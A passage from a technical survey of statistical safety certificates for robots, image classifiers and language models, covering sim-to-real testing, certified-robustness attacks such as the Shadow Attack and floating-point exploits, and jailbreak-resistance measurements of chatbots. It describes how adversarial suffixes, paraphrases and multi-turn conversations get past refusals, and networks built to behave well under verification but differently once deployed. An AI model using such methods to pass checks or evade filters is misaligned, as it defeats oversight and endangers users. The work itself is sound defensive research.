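Bad predictions leave the certificate wide but still valid. If the true success rate were 0.5, successes and failures would be equally likely, so the two multipliers in each row would average exactly 1. No stake makes money on average against the true value, so by Ville's inequality the account betting against it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20.

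Chen and Weng tested the method on synthetic data and on results from three real robots: a wheeled robot with an arm, a quadruped and a humanoid. Its certificates were on average 51.6 per cent narrower than those of nine other methods. This average leaves out SureSim, which they could apply to only one task. The advantage shrank to 32 per cent with 30 or fewer trials and to 10 per cent with 10 or fewer. Their worst set of simulators, which was biased, still narrowed the certificates by 23 per cent on average, but the results varied so much that some certificates were probably wider.

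The experiments on the wheeled robot and the quadruped replayed recorded test results and used generic probability distributions, with many different means and variances, instead of robot simulators. The gain in those tests therefore came from including some good guesses among many, not from accurate physics. For the humanoid, three physics simulators with different settings did about as well as much larger sets of generic distributions.

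### Testing a new controller on an old one's data

These trials still require running the new controller on the real robot, which is a problem if the controller might be unsafe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids this by using data from a controller that already operates safely. Its method, Dejavu, uses the simulator only to train candidates to replace that controller.

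The test relies on importance weighting, which counts each logged action in proportion to how much more or less often the candidate would take it than the current controller does. Suppose the current controller takes a short cut in 10 per cent of runs, and the candidate would take it in 50 per cent. Each logged short cut then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each logged detour 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. If one short cut in five ends in a collision and detours never do, 2 per cent of logged runs end in a collision. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.2 × 5, or 10 per cent, which is the candidate's true collision rate, calculated without running the candidate on the robot.

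In a run with many decisions, the weight at each step is the product of all the ratios up to that point. The estimated cost of the run is

the sum over all steps of: discount × product of ratios so far × cost at that step

where the discount makes later costs count for less. Averaged over logged runs, this equals the candidate's expected cost. A betting test turns the logged values into an upper bound, which remains valid however often the engineer checks it. The candidate goes into service only if the bound is within the cost limit. If a poor simulator produces an unsafe candidate, the test should reject it, and a candidate that is only just safe needs more data to pass.

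Engineers who keep improving a robot will run many such tests, and a 5 per cent risk of error in each would soon add up. Tangri and Calliess therefore limit the total risk to 7.5 per cent across all future tests. They divide this total into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which sum to 1. Each controller in service gets one share, which they split among the candidates that might replace it. They fix the split before collecting the data, so they can test several candidates on the same log.

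Smaller shares make the tests harder to pass, so when a candidate passes, the allowance for its test carries over to the next round. This does not increase the total risk. If the new controller is safe, the test made no error and its allowance is unused. If it is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and further errors do not affect it. In a long series of successes, each test can still use an allowance of about 4.8 per cent. Another 2.5 per cent covers the possibility that the first controller was unsafe, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe one is at most 10 per cent.

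### Results with deliberately wrong simulators

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks for which they had made the training simulators too optimistic. A second simulator with different settings stood in for reality, and they used no physical robot. In the first task, a running robot had to obey a speed limit, but its motors were 10 to 30 per cent stronger in the stand-in than in training. In the second, a robot had to reach its goals without entering hazard zones, and in the stand-in its commands also took effect one step late. In the third, the controller had to cross a frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles, and its moves succeeded only 30 to 40 per cent of the time in the stand-in, compared with 50 per cent in training.

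Over 20 runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its error budget and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. An older method that also tests candidates on logged data barely improved on the starting controller. A method that learned directly in the stand-in for reality earned the most reward but often deployed unsafe controllers. Twenty runs test the guarantee only roughly, since a 10 per cent limit allows two failures in 20 on average.

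SPiDR was also safe in all three tasks, though it earned less reward. But Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight separately for each task by trying several values in the stand-in for reality. On a physical robot, this tuning could have involved running unsafe controllers, which weakens the claim that SPiDR needs no real data.

Dejavu needed an average of 9.6 million steps for the running task, which would take 53 hours on a robot that acts 50 times a second.

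### What a poor simulator can still affect

Chen and Weng, like Tangri and Calliess, claim that the simulator's quality affects how much real data their methods need but not whether the guarantee is valid. This is correct for the betting certificate, because its proof holds for any stakes fixed in advance. But the proof assumes that the real trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. If a robot is tested on a dry floor and then works on a wet one, the interval describes its success rate on the dry floor, not the wet one. SureSim has the same limitation.

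Dejavu also assumes that its first controller is safe and that its logged runs are independent and come from a system whose dynamics do not change. Tangri and Calliess leave robots that run without resets, or whose dynamics drift, to future work. The current controller must also sometimes take every action that the candidate might take, because a controller that always takes the same action in a given state provides no evidence about the alternatives.

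The most doubtful assumption is that the importance weights stay bounded. Ten decisions, each with a ratio of 5, produce a weight of nearly 10 million, so Dejavu caps the weights, at about 2.7 in these experiments. Capping a weight can make the candidate look safer than it is. If no weight had exceeded the cap, the average weight after capping would be 1, but it was 0.80 in the running task, 0.92 in the hazard task and 0.98 on the lake, so the assumption failed in all three.

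The resulting error could be large in principle. If the average weight in the running task were 0.80 at every step, the paper's formula would allow the estimated cost to be too low by as much as 20, when the cost limit was only 5. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the cap removes less weight in the early steps, which count most, and few steps are likely to incur the maximum cost. Separate test runs also found no more unsafe controllers than the error budget allows, but Dejavu is meant to establish safety before any such runs.

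A poor simulator could also weaken the guarantee indirectly. To keep the weights small, Tangri and Calliess penalise candidates during training for departing from the current controller, but they measure the departure in the states that occur in simulation. The real robot may reach other states, where the two controllers differ more and the weights exceed the cap. An engineer could notice this in the logs, because the average capped weight would fall further below 1.

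## Certified image classifiers attacked outside the assumed set

A robot's logs can show that it no longer behaves like its model, but an image classifier usually has no such record because it receives only the final picture, without the original to compare it with. An attacker can often create an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that people notice nothing but a neural network labels it differently. Many early defences failed as soon as someone designed a stronger attack, so researchers began to look for certificates that cover every attack up to a given size.

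### A ball of small pixel changes

The disturbance here is a list of numbers δ, one for each colour value of each pixel, which the attacker adds to the image. The usual threat model limits its size, measured by an ℓp norm:

‖δ‖ = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + …)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the ℓp distance between two images is ordinary distance, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the largest change to any single value. All images within a chosen radius of the original form a ball, which is the uncertainty set. A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives every image in the ball the same label.

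These balls are popular because attacks within them are easy to construct and because people tend to overlook small changes. But the norm is a poor measure of what people see. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1 lets an attacker change one value by all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. Nobody could see the difference if all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image were raised by one level, yet that change has a norm of 1.52 and falls outside the ball.

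### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best-known certificate for ℓ2 balls. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Suppose that the network gives the most common label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

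r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, so r is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. All we know about the network is that it labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies A. Among all such classifiers, we look for the one whose majority label an attacker could flip with the smallest change to the image. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst case has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change, with B on the far side. For 99 per cent of the noisy copies to fall on the near side, the boundary must be 2.33σ, or 1.16, from the image. A change of exactly 1.16 moves the image onto the boundary, where half the copies fall on each side, and any smaller change leaves A in the majority. We cannot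 improve the bound without knowing more about the network, because the worst-case classifier also labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies A.

The theorem assumes nothing about the network's design, so it applies to networks of any size. The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, typically with 100,000 noisy copies of the image and a 0.1 per cent chance that the certificate is wrong. With these settings, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if the network gives every copy the same label.

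Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which also hides detail and lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67 per cent of images correctly and certified the correct label at that radius for 49 per cent. For a radius of 3, the best classifier's figures were 44 and 12 per cent.

### Certificates for the wrong label

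In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) attacked certified classifiers with changes far outside the ball. Their Shadow Attack does not limit the norm of a change but penalises features that make it visible, such as rough texture and strong colour shifts, so the result often looks like a soft change in lighting. The attack also searches for images whose noisy copies nearly all receive the same wrong label, because this agreement produces a large certificate. In one example, a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook.

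The attack found a mislabelled version of every image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. A restricted form of the attack, which could only lighten or darken pixels, succeeded for 98.5 per cent of images. The table shows the average certified radius for natural and attacked images. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
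|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels came with larger certified radii than the right ones. On ImageNet, their radii were only slightly larger at the lowest noise level and no larger at the other two. However, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

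They also attacked networks with a different type of certificate, which bounds how far each layer's output can move if no pixel value changes by more than a fixed amount. When that amount was 8 of 255 levels, eight large networks on average gave a correct, certified label to 29 per cent of natural images and a wrong but certified label to 33 per cent of attacked images.

These attacks do not contradict the theorem. In one ImageNet example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.13 and the attacked version had a radius of 0.24. If both certificates hold and the labels differ, the two balls cannot overlap, so the images must be at least 0.37 apart. The attacker had moved the image out of one ball and to the center of another. Each certificate correctly guaranteed that changes within its radius would not alter the label, but a user who took "certified" to mean "safe" or "correct" would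 have been wrong.

### What a certificate can tell its user

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this misreading is built into how researchers present certificates. The radius bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different label. Papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is true only if the input's label is correct. Researchers can check that on a test set, but a deployed system cannot. If the input is already an adversarial example, the nearest image with a different label may be harmless.

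Their extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label with probability 0.75. With two labels and σ = 0.5, the formula certifies every image with a radius of 0.34. These certificates are valid but contain no information about the images.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a network that judges whether a person in a photograph is smiling. The network was smoothed without being retrained to cope with noise. At σ = 1, it answered "no smile" every time, yet its certified accuracy was still 45 per cent, presumably because 45 of the 100 people in the test were not smiling. In a second task, where a network labels each pixel of a face, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 reduced the share of pixels without a certified answer from 40 to 9 per cent, but the labels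 became almost worthless.

Cullen and colleagues describe the use of small certificates to detect attacks as a heuristic without theoretical backing. It relies on adversarial examples often lying close to a decision boundary. The Shadow Attack results support their assessment. Rejecting images with small certified radii would have had some success on ImageNet at high noise, but on CIFAR-10 it would have rejected more natural images than attacked ones. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, also found that publishing certificates can help an attacker find smaller changes that alter the label.

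A certificate is still useful when something else limits the attacker. Suppose we know that nobody can change an image by more than 0.5, and an image arrives with a certified radius of 1.16. The original must lie within 0.5 of it, so the classifier would have given the original the same label. We therefore know, without seeing the original, that no attack changed the label. But the limit of 0.5 has to come from knowledge of the camera, the network connection or the attacker, because the classifier can't measure it.

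Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They accept that certificates can improve security, but expect users to neglect other precautions if they hear the word "guarantee". They offer no study of users to support this prediction, but the mathematical part of their argument does not depend on it.

### Certificates for rotation, camera motion and meaning

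If an ℓ2 ball is the wrong set, an obvious response is to certify a better one. Ordinary changes in lighting or angle can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40 per cent cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4 to 21.8 per cent. A rotation of a few degrees is a very large change in ℓ2 norm, although the angle alone describes it completely. A ball large enough to contain all the rotated images would consist almost entirely of images with noise that no camera produces.

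For changes such as blur, Li and colleagues apply smoothing to the change itself, classifying many randomly blurred copies of an image instead of noisy ones. Rotation is harder because rotated pixels fall between grid points, so their values must be interpolated. They therefore check many sample angles and bound how much the image can change between them. They certified correct labels for 30.4 per cent of ImageNet images under rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

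Aircraft makers want guarantees without a sampling error. A method by researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA draws two straight lines for each pixel, one below and one above its value at the sampled angles. It then moves the lines far enough apart to cover every value the pixel could take between samples, and a verification program checks the network for every image between the lines. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) report that their version of this calculation is up to 526 times faster than its predecessor. They intend it for networks that detect runways during landing.

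Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend the approach to a camera that moves in three dimensions, and find weaknesses in both standard test networks and a runway classifier. The new set of disturbances is much closer to what a landing aircraft encounters, but it is still an assumed set. The formulas assume a known lens, a mostly flat scene such as a road sign or a runway, and nothing that blocks the view as the camera moves. A parked vehicle in front of the runway would break the last assumption.

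A third approach specifies the change in words. Some models convert both images and text into points in the same space and label an image by the nearest caption. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", to define a direction in that space. They then calculate exactly where the label changes as the image's point moves in that direction. For one photograph of a gyoza, a Japanese dumpling, the label held for the first 77 per cent of the path and then became "samosa". The calculation assumes that closeness in the model's space measures meaning, and the certificate does not cover a real photograph of a triangular gyoza if its point lies off the path.

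Niazi and colleagues instead derive the assumed set from data. For each image, they find the 500 most similar images in the training data, measure how these differ from one another, and add noise only along those differences. The certified region is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where real photographs vary more. At σ = 1, their method certified correct answers for 86 per cent of faces, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary smoothing.

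That comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the same σ produces noise of different sizes for the two methods, as Niazi and colleagues acknowledge. The ellipsoid also has zero width in directions not found in the data, so it excludes most of the pixel changes that an ordinary ball covers. The certificate also holds only if the classifier keeps using the neighbours of the original image. Under attack, a deployed system would see only the altered image and look up that image's neighbours instead.

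### Several sets at once

Defending against several kinds of change at once can be impossible even when each is easy to defend against on its own. Suppose an image has one strong value, 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and 100 weak values, each 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. One attacker can change a single value by up to 2, and another can change every value by up to 0.2. A classifier that adds up the weak values is always right against the first attacker, and one that looks only at the strong value is always right against the second. But the first attacker can turn a cat into an image with a strong value of −1 and weak values of 0.1, and the second can turn a dog into the same image, so no classifier can label it correctly in both cases.

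Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that trade-offs between robustness to different types of perturbation must exist in a simple statistical setting. They found similar trade-offs on real image datasets, where a network trained against several attacks at once was less accurate against each than a network trained against that attack alone.

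A certificate can be translated from one norm to another, but this usually doesn't help. Cullen and colleagues proved that if an attacker can change every value in an image with d values, an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees protection only against changes of up to r/√d per value. For the radius of 1.16 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is three quarters of one brightness level. Separate certificates for two disturbances also leave gaps, because an image that is both rotated and noisy may lie in neither certified set. Li and colleagues certify some combinations directly, such as blur with a brightness change.

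Since no list of disturbance sets is complete, researchers also test classifiers on changes they were not designed for. Certified classifiers failed one such test, the Shadow Attack. Li and colleagues report better results for their own classifiers on standard collections of corrupted images, which include types of damage they had not certified against. Niazi and colleagues trained smile classifiers on pictures of people without glasses, then tested them on pictures of people wearing glasses. The classifiers still certified many correct answers, but fewer than on faces like those in the training set. These results do not guarantee how a classifier will perform under other unforeseen changes.

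### Changes that should alter the label

A wider set is not always better, because some changes should change the label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes to images that altered what people saw in them. Certified classifiers provably kept the old label, which was now wrong.

Norms measure the size of a change regardless of what the changed pixels depict, so it is hard to exclude changes that alter an image's correct label. A few strokes can turn one handwritten digit into another, and a radius large enough to include many harmless changes may also include those strokes.

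Sets based on meaning run into the same conflict. The gyoza that became a samosa looks like a failure if the cook only folded the dough differently, but the new label is correct if triangular pastries of that kind are samosas. Niazi and colleagues report that their noise alters smiles and opens or closes mouths, in a test where the network was classifying smiles. The certified changes are much smaller than the noise, but if the certified region grew far enough in those directions, the network would have to keep the label "smile" for a face that was no longer smiling. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes leave the correct label unchanged, and for photographs nobody can write that decision as a formula.

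### Errors in the arithmetic

A certificate can also fail for an image well inside the assumed set, because the proofs describe networks that calculate with exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Ignoring rounding is an error in the model of the plant, like the wrong input gain in Doyle's example.

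Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can search systematically for certificate failures caused by floating-point rounding. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found such failures in networks that nobody had tampered with. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, their search found a differently labelled image within the certified radius in up to 15 per cent of attempts when they measured the distance with ordinary software. It succeeded less often when they also allowed for rounding in that measurement. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not solve the problem in general, because the error depends on the network and the data. Some attacks still worked with a margin of 0.1.

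Rounding can also invalidate the certificates that randomized smoothing produces. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a one-pixel classifier that received a certified radius of 1.26 around a brightness of 0.82, although its label was different at a brightness of 0, which is inside that radius. The proof relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images overlapping, so that a copy cannot be traced to one image. But rounding leaves traces of the original value in the last digits of the sum of image and noise, and this classifier was designed to detect them. Voráček and Hein warn that a company could use the same trick to obtain impressive certificates on a known test set. Their corrected procedure takes almost no extra computation for images and gave nearly the same radii as before for the ordinary classifiers they tried.

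Calculating a certificate exactly does not guarantee that it holds, because the deployed network still rounds its calculations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that uses exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof. For three normally trained networks, his search found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none at the radii people actually use.

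He then altered the networks by adding a huge constant to an inner layer and subtracting its effect in the next. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but with rounding it leaves large errors. The altered digit network was still 98.3 per cent accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, so neither figure revealed the problem. Murray's search refuted 24 of those certificates, or 0.25 per cent. On two other datasets it refuted 2.5 and 7.9 per cent. The true numbers may be higher because the search does not find every counterexample.

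Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that identify the machine they run on from the order and precision of its calculations. Such a network can behave well during verification and differently once deployed. None of the verifiers they tested detected this difference. They conclude that verification has to cover the deployed program and its hardware, which is much harder when the order of operations varies between runs.

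For ordinary networks, the practical risk from rounding seems small, and unlike the choice of a threat model, it has a technical remedy. Murray's new certifier calculates how far rounding could shift the network's outputs anywhere in the ball and requires a correspondingly larger margin. It takes milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that his search had refuted. It also rejected few valid ones except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of those lost. The proof assumes that the hardware follows a standard rounding rule. It covers the method, but nobody has formally verified the Python program that implements it.

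## Modelling the users of a language model as a disturbance

For a language model, the disturbance is what people type, and a certificate needs an uncertainty set or a distribution for those messages. A ball of small changes suits text even less than it suits photographs. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out that text consists of discrete symbols and varies in length, so methods that assume a fixed list of numbers don't carry over directly. The usual substitute is edit distance, which *AdaptDel* (2025) defines as the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

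Edit distance ignores meaning. Adding "not" to "It is safe to take these tablets together" reverses its meaning with a single edit. A complete paraphrase may be many edits away and mean the same thing, although a model may respond to it very differently. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how often several small models would give a harmful reply. For a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million. A paraphrase that replaced four words with near-synonyms raised it to 28 per cent.

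Small changes also lose their justification, because a user who wants a harmful answer has nobody to hide the wording from.

Another option is to convert sentences into points and certify a region around each point. *NLP Verification* (2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such regions and the sentences they are meant to represent. One remedy is to rewrite a sentence in many ways and enclose the resulting points in a geometric shape, but this depends on anticipating the right kinds of rewriting.

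### Bounded edits

For text classifiers, researchers have adapted randomized smoothing by deleting random words instead of adding noise. Suppose the classifier gives a label to a share p of the shortened copies, and each word has a probability q of being deleted. After r edits, the share is still at least

p − (1 − q^r)

a bound that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) takes from earlier work. The reason is that with probability q^r the deletions remove every edited word. If q is 0.9 and p is 1, the label keeps its majority for up to six edits, but the classifier has to work with about one word in ten.

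*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler certificate for harmful requests. The uncertainty set contains every input made of a harmful prompt P followed by at most d tokens (words or pieces of words). A safety filter checks the whole input, then the input with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to d. If the filter flags any version, the procedure rejects the input.

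If an attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is P itself, so the procedure rejects the input whenever the filter classifies P as harmful. The guaranteed detection rate under attack is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. This was 92 per cent for a filter built on the language model Llama 2, and 100 per cent on 120 test prompts for DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had trained for the task. Without the erasing, an attack with 20 added tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate from 100 per cent to zero.

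The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For an input of 100 tokens, of which up to 20 may be the attacker's, the number of versions to check is:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than 10²⁰ |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for two scattered tokens took about as long, but checking for six took 28 seconds.

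Each additional check can also reject a harmless prompt by mistake. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version accepted 97 per cent of safe prompts, but its accuracy fell faster when the added block could be anywhere. The DistilBERT version accepted about 98 per cent in both cases, probably because its training included shortened versions of safe prompts.

Some mistakes are unavoidable because added words can make a harmful request harmless. Suppose a moderator types "How do I build a bomb?" and then asks why a chatbot should refuse that question. Erasing the second sentence leaves a harmful request, so the procedure must reject the whole message. Certified image classifiers have the same problem when a small change should alter the label.

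The certificate also does not cover a user who asks for the same thing in words that the filter doesn't recognise, perhaps in another language. Erasing tokens doesn't help, because the message contains no harmful prompt that the filter would flag. The Llama 2 filter missed 8 per cent of the harmful test prompts even without an attack. The operator cannot tell from a message alone whether it lies in the assumed set, because that depends on a shorter prompt that the operator never saw.

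### A distribution over conversations

If no set of edits describes users well, a certificate can assume a probability distribution instead. In the narrowest version, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a single prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) applies this type of analysis to a distribution of prompts. For each of five models, it finds with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the adversarial prompts in one distribution are risky, meaning the model reveals an address from a leaked set of Enron emails with probability above 10 per cent.

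But people usually send more than one message, and earlier messages affect later replies. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, therefore define a distribution over whole conversations. They start from a harmful request and ask three language models to name related people or books and write several questions about each, which gives 100 questions per request. If the request concerns explosives, one of the people might be Alfred Nobel. They then build a graph by linking questions that are similar in meaning but not nearly identical.

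A simulated user is a random process on this graph. In one version, the user picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. In a second, the user moves from each question to a linked one, as people do when they stay on a topic. A third also requires the last question to be close to the harmful request. In a fourth, the user takes the model's refusals into account when choosing questions.

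For each request and process, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations and used GPT-4o to judge whether the replies were catastrophic. They then computed a 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. If none of the 50 conversations fails, the upper limit is the rate p at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent:

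(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p = 7.1 per cent

The formula requires only that the conversations are independent draws from the chosen process, regardless of how the language model works. But lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a failure.

The table shows the median lower and upper limits over 40 cybercrime requests, in per cent. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

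| Model | Random questions, some jailbreaks | Linked questions | Linked questions, harmful ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7 | 0–11 | 0–11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21 | 12–37 | 20–47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31 | 23–51 | 31–60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66 | 26–55 | 43–72 |
| Mistral Large | 65–89 | 40–69 | 53–81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94 | 47–75 | 54–81 |

The measured failure rate depends heavily on the choice of simulated user. Random questions with jailbreaks produced the most failures in DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large but the fewest in Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b. A developer who had certified Claude Sonnet 4 only with random questions and jailbreaks would have reported an upper limit of 21 per cent, while the lower and upper limits for linked questions with a harmful ending were 20 and 47 per cent.

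Conversations also revealed failures that single questions missed, because models sometimes refused a question asked on its own but answered it in the middle of a longer exchange. Wang and colleagues sent each question on its own and measured how often the reply was harmful. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower limit for conversations exceeded this single-question rate by more than 5 percentage points in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime request and process.

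None of these figures estimates how often real conversations go wrong. Every simulated user asks about a dangerous subject, which most people never do, so the failure rate among real users could be far lower. It could also be higher than the certified limit. Suppose a model's failure rate has an upper limit of 7.1 per cent, but a tenth of real conversations come from a process the simulation doesn't model. Since all of those might fail, the limit rises to 0.9 × 7.1 + 10, or 16.4 per cent. Simulating more conversations would tighten the first term but wouldn't reduce the 10.

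These processes don't describe users like the journalist Kevin Roose. In 2023 he had a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. According to *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024), the conversation began normally and gradually became troubling as his questions turned to abstract and personal subjects. He could respond to whatever the chatbot had just written, and he wasn't working towards a harmful request on a list.

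A model that includes such users would have to give the probability of each next message given the whole conversation so far. Angell and colleagues describe how such a simulator could be combined with their estimates, but leave doing so to future work. An operator could use the tests for distribution shift described earlier to compare real conversations with the simulated ones. These tests can show that the assumed distribution is wrong, but they don't provide a better one.

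### From test queries to deployment

Even a test that samples prompts from the right distribution may be too small to include the worst ones. If one prompt in a hundred million causes a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably find no failures, but ten billion prompts from users will cause about a hundred.

Testing one reply per prompt also does not show how close a model came to failing. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

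*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast larger ones. It defines a query's elicitation probability p as the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. It then estimates Q(n), the value of p that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. For a deployment with n queries, Q(n) is a forecast of the highest p among them.

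The method has three steps:

1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
3. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives a forecast score of −(log n + b)/a.

A straight line here means that the exponent of p, written as a power of ten, shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures would thus predict that one query in 100,000 fails at least one time in ten.

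The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose tail gives a straight line on this scale. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a more general model, in which a shape parameter determines how heavy the tail is. Such estimates use only the few largest observations, so a forecast from 1,000 queries may depend on ten of them.

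To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

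A factor of 50 is a large error, but the probabilities involved were often tiny. In a smaller and more realistic test, which sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The method also did well with ordinary developer instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant. Its forecasts of the highest probability that a model would choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

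A deployment can be risky even if each query is very unlikely to cause harm. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by combining the observed and extrapolated probabilities.

The method produces forecasts rather than certificates, because it gives no limit that holds with a stated confidence. It also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues obtained accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but they had split one collection of paraphrases at random, which made the assumption true.

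*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when the true tail doesn't follow the line. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than the line implies, and too high if it is lighter. The problem is more serious when a rare kind of query is missing from the test. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to a kind that fails half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99 per cent chance of containing none, so its forecast would be the same as if such queries didn't exist. A deployment of a million queries would contain about ten.

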